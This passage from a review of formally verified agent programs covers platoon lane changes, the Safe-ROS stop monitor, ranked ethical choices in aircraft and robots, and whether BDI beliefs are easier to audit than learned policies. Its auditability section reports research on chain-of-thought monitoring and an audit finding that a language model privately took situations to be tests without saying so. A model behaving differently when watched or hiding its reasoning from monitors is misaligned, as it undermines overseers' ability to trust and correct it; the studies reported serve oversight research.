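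The theorem also excludes requirements that mix time and belief. One can verify that a vehicle finishes joining within 90 seconds, or that its agent believes it has permission. But neither check would cover a requirement that the agent believe within two seconds that the vehicle ahead is braking.

The most serious gap is that the verified program does not handle slow communication between the vehicles, a failure that a platoon is likely to meet. When this happens, the platoon should either keep going safely until communication recovers or dissolve. Kamali and colleagues left out both procedures because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. The checks do cover normal joining and leaving.

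Within these limits, the evidence concerns the program that drives the vehicles. The same Gwendolen code controlled cars in the racing simulator TORCS, and the researchers also tried the system on small outdoor rovers. They did not verify the speed and steering controllers, which they left to established control engineering methods.

### Adding space

The original study assumed that lane changes were safe. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller that decides whether a lane is free. The controller uses reservations, which cover the space a vehicle needs, including its braking distance, and claims, which work much like turn signals and mark the space a vehicle would like to occupy.

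To change lane, the controller first places a claim on the neighbouring lane. If the claim overlaps with another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits. If the overlap lasts too long, it withdraws the claim and reports failure to the agent. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation. The vehicle then briefly holds both lanes, and gives up the old one once the manoeuvre is complete.

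The safety requirement is that no two reservations overlap. Linker had already proved this in Isabelle/HOL for a general kind of lane-change controller, so it was enough to show that the platoon's controller is a special case. The platoon's controller qualifies because it never turns a claim into a reservation while there is an overlap. Model checking in Uppaal then showed, for a leader and four vehicles, that the system cannot get stuck, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time bounds remain the same.

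The proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that all follow the same protocol for changing lanes. A human driver who swerves into the gap violates these assumptions. The study models the lane-change controller only as an automaton, so the result applies to a design, not running code.

Kamali and colleagues did not repeat the 12-hour checks. They argue that the new controller allows only the same sequences of interactions with the agent as before, so the old results still apply. Reusing results in this way is the main practical benefit of separating the parts. However, they describe the agent program as reused "with only minor changes", and a program model checker's results cover only the code it ran. Someone would have to show that the changes cannot affect the verified properties, or run AJPF again.

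### A verified agent that watches an unverified robot

In the aircraft and the platoon, the agent makes all the high-level decisions. In *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), an unverified system drives the robot, and the verified agent only stops the robot if it gets too close to an obstacle. The unverified system could include neural networks, which nobody has to verify as long as the agent can always intervene. ROS is the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting a robot's software components.

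The robot is a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that inspects a nuclear waste store. Standard ROS software plans its path using a laser scanner. The agent is a Gwendolen program with a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

A Java program reads the scanner and supplies `too_close` when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The action `stop_moving` signals a Python component between the path planner and the wheels, and this component then replaces every movement command with zero speed.

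The safety requirement is that the robot stop immediately. AJPF cannot express "immediately", so Benjumea and colleagues verified a weaker property:

□(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped)

The environment printed for this check supplies `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. The agent therefore never believes that it is too close, and the formula holds whatever the plan contains, even if the plan is empty. Supplying `too_close` at random as well would make the check meaningful. The program would still pass, because its plan adds `stopped` right after sending the signal. Because the plan adds this belief itself, the belief shows only that the agent has asked the robot to stop.

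Benjumea and colleagues rewrote the Python component's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and verified that version instead of the Python code. They proved that it sends zero speed while a stop request is active and otherwise passes on commands unchanged. In the Dafny version, a stop request stays active until a message cancels it, but according to their description of the Python component, the robot moves again once no new stop signals arrive. This difference matters for safety because it affects when the robot may start moving again.

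The tests give more direct evidence about the robot. In a simulated waste store, the agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to adjust the path planner. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. But the agent and the path planner shared a computer and a laser scanner, so a fault in either device could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues aim to separate them fully in the final system. They note that stopping is not always safe, for example next to a hazard, and that a simple hardware switch could do what the present agent does. They plan to use agents for tasks that such a switch could not do, like guiding the robot back to a door.

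*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) proposes another design for nuclear sites, again with a BDI agent at its centre. All of the robot's information passes through the agent and a component that explains the agent's decisions. An inspector could ask why the robot cannot go to a certain waypoint. The agent would try out the instruction without moving the robot and report, for example, that the waypoint is too close to a drum of waste. Nobody had yet implemented the design, so the paper adds no verification result.

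### Has any of this supported a certification?

To certify a system, an applicant has to convince a legal authority that the relevant safety requirements have been addressed. None of these studies reports that an authority accepted a model-checking result for certification. They present their results as evidence that might one day be used. An authority would also have to know which part of the system each result concerns.

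| System | Checked on the agent's own code | Proved of a separate model | Simulated or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft | choice of flight phase, clearances, polling | none for the full agent; a reduced agent kept 500 feet away in a model of a head-on encounter | flights in a simulator |
| Cruise control | no acceleration or lane change unless the agent believes it is safe | no collisions if cars follow the distance rules | driving in a simple simulation |
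| Platoon | a follower's steps for joining and leaving | timing of the whole platoon, safe lane changes | driving in a simulator, trials with rovers |
| Safe-ROS | stopping after `too_close`, in an environment that never supplies it as printed | priority of the stop signal | inspections in a simulator and a laboratory |

Verifying unmanned aircraft was difficult partly because there were no settled regulations to satisfy. In 2014, Webster and colleagues described a deadlock in which manufacturers wanted rules before they invested, while regulators were reluctant to write rules for aircraft that nobody yet flew routinely in shared airspace. British guidelines required only that an unmanned aircraft be as safe as a manned one, behave equivalently, and be transparent to other users of the airspace. International guidance also required a remote pilot, so Webster and colleagues assumed that a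 person could take control at any time.

Even if all the Rules of the Air had been formalised, agreement with them would be only one piece of evidence for certification. Webster and colleagues suggest that the airframe and automatic flight controls could follow the existing route to certification, leaving the decision-making program as the main new item to certify. The authority would then have to judge whether each formula captures its rule, and the formula about fuel shows that the two can easily differ.

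Benjumea and colleagues write that operators of British nuclear sites or their regulators would also have to accept both software tools, Dafny and the framework that contains AJPF, before anyone could use the robot in practice. The robot's operating system does not have a safety certificate either.

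## Can an agent's ethical choices be verified?

Breaking a rule is sometimes the safest thing an aircraft can do. People expect a human pilot to ignore the Rules of the Air when lives depend on it, but the agents in the previous section had no general way of deciding when to do so. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an agent an explicit ranking of outcomes to avoid. A model checker can then test whether the agent's choices follow the ranking.

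### Choosing the least serious violation

Their language, Ethan, extends Gwendolen. It assumes that the programmer's ordinary plans are ethical, for example because a checker has shown that they follow the Rules of the Air. The agent considers ethics only when none of these plans fits the situation, or when it has tried those that fit and they haven't worked. It then takes three steps:

1. It sends its goal to a separate planner, along with a list of the ethical concerns that apply. It keeps the ranking to itself.
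2. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate.
3. The agent tries the most ethical plan. If that fails, it tries the most ethical of the rest.

In the prototype, the planner was just a fixed list of plans for each scenario.

The concerns depend on the context, which here means the phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each concern has the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is the outcome to avoid and i is a rank, which is higher for more serious violations.

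To compare two plans, the agent counts the violations at each rank, starting with the most serious. At the first rank where the counts differ, the plan with fewer violations is the more ethical one. If nᵢ(p) is the number of concerns of rank i that plan p might violate, then p is more ethical than q if there is a rank i such that

nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q), and nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every rank k > i.

Plans are equally ethical if they involve the same number of violations at every rank. One violation at a high rank outweighs any number at lower ranks.

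The first clause of the printed definition contains a misprint. It requires plan q to have a violation more serious than all of q's own, which is impossible, and should refer to p's violations instead. The misprint is harmless because the second clause counts violations rank by rank and already covers the intended case.

The slides of a later talk by Dennis, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe the order slightly differently. Concerns that both plans violate are set aside, and the plans are compared by the worst of their other violations. If these are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. Suppose p violates one concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while q violates a different concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Counting rank by rank, p is better because only q has a violation at rank 3. Under a literal reading of the slides, q is better because it has two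 violations and p has three. The two versions agree on every scenario in the original paper, but a designer would have to choose one version before a checker could test it.

### The brake failure

In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The agent's ordinary plans require working brakes, so it requests new plans from the planner and receives three.

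| Plan | What it puts at risk | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | runway lights (2), own aircraft (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn right | a person (3), own aircraft (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go straight on | a manned aircraft (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going straight on is the worst plan because it is the only one with a violation at rank 4. Turning right is worse than turning left because of its violation at rank 3. The agent therefore turns left, although this plan has as many violations as turning right and one more than going straight on.

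In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has nowhere safe to land. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. Landing in the field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, which has rank 3, so the agent chooses the road. Landing in a field with people in it is worse than either, because the concern about people has rank 5.

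### What AJPF verified

Dennis and colleagues checked a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. The agent first turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. If this fails, it has three more plans:

- Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (φ₁, rank 2).
- An emergency landing risks flying too low (φ₂, rank 2), hitting objects on the ground (φ₃, rank 3) and hitting an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4).
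- Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4).

The other aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment, so each plan might succeed or fail. AJPF verified four properties, one for each concern. The property for φ₃, for example, is

□(B concern(φ₃) ⇒ B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

The agent believes `concern(φ₃)` when its current plan risks violating φ₃. It believes `others_violate` when every untried plan risks violating something on the list. The formula therefore allows the agent to risk hitting objects on the ground only if every untried plan risks that or something worse. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and visited 54 states.

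These four properties do not capture the whole ranking. Suppose a faulty agent turned left and then made an emergency landing before trying to return to base. Returning to base is more ethical than landing, because both risk hitting an aircraft but landing also violates two other concerns. The faulty agent would still pass all four checks, since the one remaining plan violates φ₄, which is on every list. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

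They also had to add beliefs and rules to the program just for the checks, because AJPF's property language has no operators for ethical concerns. They considered this undesirable, since such additions could affect how the program runs.

According to Dennis, other checks of the aircraft used AJPF to give unnamed plans every combination of violations and test whether the agent always chose the least unethical plan. These checks test the ordering rule more generally because they don't depend on the plans in one scenario.

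### A robot that predicts the consequences

A robot can produce its own labels for the planner by simulating its actions. Alan Winfield and colleagues built small robots with a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action before the robot moves. In their experiments, other robots stood in for people walking towards a hole, and the robot could make them turn aside by getting in their way. It succeeded in every run with one person, but with two it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

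Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine with the AIL classes so that AJPF could check it. Their engine selects actions in the following way:

1. It simulates every available action and records what happens to the people and to the robot.
2. It adds up the harm to people from each action and keeps the actions with the lowest total.
3. Among these, it keeps the actions with the least harm to the robot.
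4. The robot carries out the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

Winfield and colleagues suggested scoring a safe outcome as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10. With these scores, the robot may bump into a person to stop them falling, though it would normally avoid collisions.

To test the engine alone, Dennis and colleagues gave it four unnamed actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, a person being in a collision, and the robot being in a collision. This gives 65,536 possible cases across the four actions. AJPF verified that if the engine selects an action predicted to let a person fall, all the other actions are predicted to do so too. It also verified that if the selected action sends the robot into the hole, every other action does the same or harms a person.

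They also checked the engine in a simple world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square, and at each step, each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its goal, but could not verify that nobody falls. According to Prism, the first person never falls, but the second falls with probability 0.71875.

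The second person falls even though the engine follows its priorities correctly. At the start, the robot can't tell that anyone is in danger, so it moves to the safe square closest to its goal, in the far corner. The hole is then between the robot and the second person. The engine considers only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless-looking move will make a later rescue impossible. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) address this kind of limitation by extending ethical principles for single actions to whole plans.

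Dennis and colleagues also report a property about rescuing the first person, h1, with r as the robot:

□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) ⇒ □¬B(r, h1(hole))

Read literally, the formula applies only to runs in which the robot believes from the first state that h1 is in danger. No such runs exist, so the formula would hold for any robot. Dennis gives a more useful version in her slides: if the robot can find a safe path to the person whenever it believes they are in danger, the person does not fall.

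Another limitation is that the checks covered a new Java program, whereas Winfield and colleagues' robots ran a Python program that chose actions differently, by a weighted score. The results for the grid also differ greatly from those for the robots, mainly because the grid is a much cruder world, in which the robot can reach any square in a single step. People also move at random in the grid, whereas in the experiments they headed steadily for the hole. The grid results are therefore weak evidence of how well the robots perform.

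### Asimov's laws on a real robot

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, reduced this gap by writing a real robot's ethical decisions in a form that AJPF could check. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test ethical code, without recommending them. The laws require a robot to protect people, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority.

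The ethical part of the robot sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that moves the motors. A simulator predicts the result of each task. If every task would let a person come too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the person's path. A decision module then compares the tasks, first by the person's distance from danger. If two tasks are equal on that measure, it compares how well they carry out any order, and if they are still equal, it compares the robot's own distance from danger. Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both pass a set threshold. A recorder stores the predictions, beliefs and comparisons behind each choice.

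Bremner and colleagues tested this with two small humanoid NAO robots. One played the person and walked at half the speed of the other, the ethical robot. The ethical robot avoided a dangerous object when it had no order to follow, but walked towards the object when ordered to. When the "person" headed for the danger, the ethical robot ignored its order, stepped in the way until the person stopped, and then obeyed. Bremner and colleagues describe one trial for each setting, which they present as representative of several.

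For the check, they automatically translated the rules of the decision module from Python into AIL data structures. AJPF supplied every possible result for the comparisons between tasks. The three properties, for a robot that has chosen task 1 over task 2, are:

- Task 2 would not have been better for the person.
- If task 2 would have followed the order better, it would have been worse for the person.
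- If task 2 would have been safer for the robot, it would have followed the order less well or been worse for the person.

| Tasks to choose from | Results AJPF supplied for the comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | every combination | 1,192 | 43 to 52 s |
| 3 | every combination | unknown | stopped after a week |
| 3 | only consistent ones | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 h |

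A third task raises the number of pairs to compare from one to three, and the random results could then be inconsistent. For example, task 1 could be better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is then best, so the module chooses nothing. Bremner and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the comparisons are consistent, and gave informal proofs that comparisons of real distances are. AJPF could then also verify that the module always eventually chooses a task.

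They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the trials where the planner added tasks, the module chose from five, the three new ones and the two original ones. The rule for choosing the best is the same for any number of tasks, so the result probably holds for five, but AJPF did not check that case.

The printed formulas also differ from the paper's descriptions of the properties. The formula for the first law has the comparison the wrong way round, and the formula for the third law confuses danger to the person with danger to the robot. All three formulas use the belief `current_plan`, but the module's rules add a belief called `current_task`. If AJPF checked formulas with this last mistake, they would hold for any program, because the agent never forms the belief `current_plan`. These may be errors only in the paper, and anyone who wants to rely on the result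 can look at the published code.

### Wrong rankings and wrong labels

None of these checks tests whether the ranking itself is right. The printed code for the brake failure scenario lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for a collision with a manned aircraft. Under the ordering rule, an agent with these ranks would go straight on and hit the manned aircraft. The paper reports that the agent turned left, so the listing is probably a misprint. But if the program had contained such an error, AJPF would not have detected it, because the agent would still have been following its ranking.

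The labels can be wrong too. If the planner failed to detect the person beside the runway, it would label turning right only with damage to the agent's own aircraft. The agent would then turn right and hit the person. Again, every check of the ranking would succeed. One label in the paper seems to be missing, since there are lights on both sides of the runway but only the plan to turn left has a label for them. This doesn't affect the choice, because the person matters more than the lights. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), states the limit in its abstract, saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

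The same applies to the NAO robot. AJPF supplied the results of the comparisons instead of running the simulator. The simulator assumes that people walk in a straight line towards an object, so if a person turned unexpectedly, the module could make a verified choice based on a wrong prediction.

Even when its labels are correct, Ethan records only that a plan risks hitting people, not how likely this is or how many people are in the way. A one per cent risk to one person counts the same as certain injury to ten, and either outweighs the certain loss of the aircraft. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, treat the choice as a planning problem with several moral theories and uncertain outcomes. They compare plans by hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure of considering how a decision would look afterwards. Their test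 case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, reject the argument that a program is "correct by construction", with nothing left to verify, if it follows a ranking that the people affected have seen and approved. They base this on a mistake they made themselves.

They were developing an agent for a smart home that can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its decisions follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. In their version, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

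1. The action itself is not bad.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences are good overall.

The model gives a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to having the lights on, which uses electricity. People can leave the house only if they can see. If there is a fire at night, the agent should obviously turn on the lights and evacuate the house, for a total value of 9. But the agent refuses, because having the lights on is a bad consequence and a means to the good one, which violates condition 4.

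All the entries in the model look reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them. They and their co-authors could not agree on how to correct the model. They now tend towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and the use of electricity would no longer be a means to the evacuation.

The paper's simplified model seems to have other problems of the same kind. The lights being on is an intended consequence of turning them on, so its negative value also violates condition 2. The only intended consequence of an evacuation is that people leave the house, and the model lists no value for this. If the value is zero, evacuating violates condition 3, and the agent would refuse to do it even in daylight.

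### Which properties should an ethical agent have?

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have checked into two classes. The first class tests whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always chooses the least bad option according to the theory. Most of the properties checked for Ethan, the consequence engine and the NAO robot belong to this class. The second class tests whether the theory has the right content, using scenarios where people know what the agent should do. For example, they tried to verify that the smart home always evacuates when there is a fire, day or night. In her slides, Dennis also lists "sanity checks", such as legal limits and safety requirements that should override everything else.

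For the aircraft that needs to land, the scenario check used four plans and varied which were available. AJPF verified that the aircraft lands on a public road only if there is no empty field. Unlike a check of the ordering rule, the scenario check can detect a wrong ranking. If somebody had entered the ranks in reverse, the agent might still choose the empty field, because landing there violates nothing. A scenario without the empty field would reveal the error, because the agent would choose a field with people over a road.

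The 2024 version of the landing example uses simpler labels. Landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines both violate only the concern about property, so the two plans are equally ethical. With the more detailed labels in the original paper, landing on the road is more ethical. A check of the ordering rule would succeed with either set of labels, and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

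An earlier paper, *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, derives properties of the first class from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules. An agent whose behaviour provably has these properties follows the ethical rule. Deriving the properties makes an engineer less likely to forget one, which could happen with the four checks of the intruder scenario, but it doesn't test whether the moral rules are in the right order.

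Checking only that ethical rules are consistent is weaker still. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) presents rules on consent and data collection for systems that use financial data in mental health. Z3, an automatic solver, confirmed that all the rules can hold at once. But in the example it found, the system collected and used no data, so the rules had nothing to restrict. The researchers therefore added a scenario for each kind of violation, such as using data after a person has withdrawn consent, and the solver showed that the rules exclude them all. They also confirmed that the rules permit data collection when the system meets every requirement, because rules that prohibited everything would have passed the other tests.

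In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose a ranking much like Ethan's, which they want to use both to train language models and to choose actions. Their program counts violations rank by rank, with protection of life at 100, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, because the truth would endanger a life. Nobody has to write an exception for lies that save lives. If two actions have the same violations, the program reports that it cannot decide rather than picking one arbitrarily.

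The program also has "hard" rules, which take precedence over all the others. In the example, the ban on discrimination is hard and the protection of life is not. The program would therefore let somebody die to avoid discriminating, whatever the number attached to life. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rule only with a case where the alternative is a minor inconvenience, so this consequence is easy to miss. A scenario check could reveal this kind of result before anyone used the program.

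Drechsler and Plump describe two related projects that specify ethical requirements in temporal logic. Priya and Rao (2025) add operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, and use automated proof to check systems that predict loan defaults and reoffending. Ghosh and Smith (2026) classify the actions of an unmanned aircraft as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse its behaviour as the context changes.

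### Who decides what the right answer is?

A scenario check needs an answer to compare the agent's choice with. This is easy for a house fire, because everyone agrees that people should get out. But people disagree about many ethical dilemmas. Dennis and Fisher cite the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one other person. Small changes in the description of such cases can change people's answers.

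One response is to rely on the values of the people the agent serves. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues argue that an agent needs to understand its user's value priorities to support them properly, and present a BDI agent that considers those priorities when it selects plans. Drechsler and Plump similarly expect institutions and cultures to choose different rankings. They think a formal model is useful because it makes the choice visible, so that people can examine and change it. They do not claim that the model settles which ranking is right.

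Another response is to ask experts. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which uses Petri nets to check ethical decisions that involve risk, describes an "ethical Turing test" that a machine passes if enough of its choices match those an ethicist would make in the same dilemmas. Users don't have to approve a formal model, but the result depends on which ethicist and dilemmas are chosen.

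The smart home's designers and any likely user wanted the same thing, but the model failed to express it, so the example does not show that the users' values are the wrong standard. It does show that people can approve each value separately without approving the decisions that follow from them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating properties into ordinary language, which would help people compare them with their requirements. That would probably not have been enough here, because it was hard to work out how the values and the five conditions interact. People could judge better if they could also see what the agent does in a range of situations, including a fire at night.

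Approval before deployment is also of limited use if the agent later learns new priorities from its users. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such an agent could store what it learns as explicit rules and rerun a standard set of scenarios whenever the rules change. It would then alert someone if a user's preferences led to a choice that conflicts with generally accepted standards.

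## Are explicit beliefs and goals easier to audit than learned policies?

The designers of the smart home could trace its refusal to evacuate to particular values and conditions, because they had stored its reasons as data. People who build BDI programs count this traceability among the programs' main advantages. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster contrast such programs with neural networks and genetic algorithms, which can also act on their own but have reasons that are "often quite opaque". A rational agent, as they use the term, has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them if necessary.

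An engineer can therefore read the agent's reasons and check them before the agent goes into use. After an accident, an investigator can look them up to find out whether the agent caused harm knowingly or because its beliefs were wrong. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* claims more cautiously that the logic behind BDI agents makes them "(relatively) easy to inspect".

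A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a learned policy is usually a neural network whose numerical settings come from training. It has no list of beliefs for an auditor to look up, but the auditor can test it, ask for its reasons if it produces text, or examine the numbers inside it.

### Stored beliefs and stated reasons

The best argument for BDI programs is that the belief an auditor reads is the same data the program uses. When the search robot detects a human on square a, the interpreter finds `human(a)` in the belief base and selects the plan HUMAN HERE, because that plan's guard tests for this belief. An investigator can confirm that the belief made the difference by loading the same state, deleting `human(a)` and rerunning the interpreter, which then selects MOVE ON. AJPF's property language cannot express that a belief was the reason for an action, but the guard and this experiment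 can establish it.

Many language models can also give reasons by writing out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that precedes the answer or action. This passage looks like a log of beliefs, but the way the model works doesn't guarantee that its action depends on the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading these passages for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

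Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where its internal activity indicated that it took the situation to be a test, although it never said so, and confirmed these cases with other methods. A model might behave differently when nobody is testing it, so an auditor would want to know whether it thinks it is being tested. These cases show that a model's text can leave this out, though not how often that happens.

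The gap in auditability may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tracks the properties that let people catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

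A log of beliefs can also mislead. In the faulty search robot, the programmer left `~B human(S)` out of the guard of MOVE ON, and the robot walked away from a person it had detected. The log would show that the robot believed `human(a)` and left anyway, which would suggest that it knowingly abandoned someone. But if the investigator deletes `human(a)` and reruns the choice, the robot still selects MOVE ON, so the belief played no part in the decision. The robot left because of the missing condition combined with the order of the plans. Neither appears in the belief base, so the investigator also needs the program and the interpreter.

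### What does a symbol mean?

In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped those parts would have. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to think that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether it still seemed to understand.

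Readers can make the same mistake with BDI programs. If somebody replaced `human` with `g34` throughout the search robot's program, its environment and the requirement, AJPF would visit the same states and reach the same verdict. The check doesn't depend on the word "human", so it cannot show that the symbol refers to humans. In Safe-ROS, `stopped` means only that the agent has sent a stop signal, but an investigator who found it in the log might wrongly conclude that the robot was standing still.

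Defenders can reply that each symbol comes from an identifiable piece of code, which engineers can read and test. To test `human`, they can put people in front of the camera and count how often the belief appears. This works well for symbols that record a sensor reading, but it is harder for a symbol such as `safe`, whose correct meaning depends on a formula for braking distances or on someone's judgement.

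### When a neural network supplies the beliefs

Many robots use a neural network to turn camera images into beliefs, so part of the agent's reasoning is again hard to read. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* allows this but restricts learning to limited tasks such as classifying images. In one of its examples, a rover in a nuclear waste store heads for waypoint C instead of B, and its operator asks why. The rover answers that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the supposed obstacle.

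If the obstacle was only a shadow, the answer still correctly explains why the agent changed course, and the picture lets the operator spot the error. Neither explains why the network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, but the BDI program has made the remaining problem smaller. People can usually tell whether a picture contains an obstacle, so engineers can measure the network's error rate on labelled pictures. It is much harder to label every decision a rover might make.

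### Many plans, or too few

A missing condition is easy to overlook even in the search robot's five plans. The more capable of the two unmanned aircraft controllers had 44 plans, and one of the example programs used to study testing had 471. Reading that many plans one at a time would not reveal how they interact. Auditors can use a model checker instead, but it checks only the properties they think to specify, and large programs take a long time to check.

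Another complaint is that hand-written plans cover too little. During verification, the satellite programmers found that they had no suitable plan for some failures. Agiollo and Omicini point out that learning can pick up complex patterns that are hard to capture in rules. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) writes that models trained on huge amounts of varied data are far more flexible than hand-engineered reasoning, but make the agent's reasoning steps and tool use less certain.

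A program of 44 plans is easier to audit than a large network partly because it does much less. Engineers can write either a BDI program or a learned policy to decide when a vehicle may join a platoon, and the BDI program is the better choice for an auditor. Nobody has a practical set of hand-written plans for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, so the two approaches can't be compared on that task.

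### Generating an explanation from the program

Auditors can find out why an agent program took a particular action without reading the whole program. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a method by Harbers and colleagues in which the agent logs its mental states and actions. When somebody asks about an action, an algorithm selects from the log the beliefs and goals that explain it.

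Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with a goal-plan tree, a diagram that shows the ways of achieving each goal and the steps each way involves. His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card. It can get better coffee from its colleague Ann's office if she is in, or buy good coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it fetched the card, the algorithm collects three kinds of reason:

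- Desires are the goals that the action served.
- Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible, along with the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- Valuings are preferences. If another option was available and the agent did not take it, the algorithm concludes that the agent preferred the option it took.

People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. When answering such contrastive questions, the algorithm omits reasons that don't bear on the choice between the two.

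| Reason for fetching its own card | Kind | Also given for "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee. | desire | no |
| It had its own card. | belief | yes |
| A staff card was available. | belief | no |
| Ann was not in her office. | belief | no |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's. | valuing | yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | valuing | no |

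Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stopped growing. This partly addresses the complaint about large programs, because an auditor who asks a specific question gets a short answer even when the program is big.

However, the explanation is only as accurate as the tree it describes. Suppose someone asks the faulty search robot why it moved on instead of reporting the human. If the tree records that the robot tries its plans in a fixed order, the answer would be that it was on square a and square b was unchecked. Both statements are true, but they don't explain why it ignored the human. If the tree leaves out the order, the answer would add that the robot preferred moving on to reporting, although nobody gave it such a preference.

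### What people made of the explanations

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* cites two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of an action. For some actions, it helped to mention the conditions that made the action possible. Researchers in the larger study suspected that people might simply have liked longer and more detailed explanations. The paper also notes that some existing methods work through debugging features, so their explanations may suit programmers better than operators or regulators.

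Winikoff ran a larger study on the website Prolific. He received 161 responses and kept 104 after removing people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers. Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and the third received none. Participants then rated their trust in each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

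| Explanation | Median trust, pancake robot | Median trust, drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |

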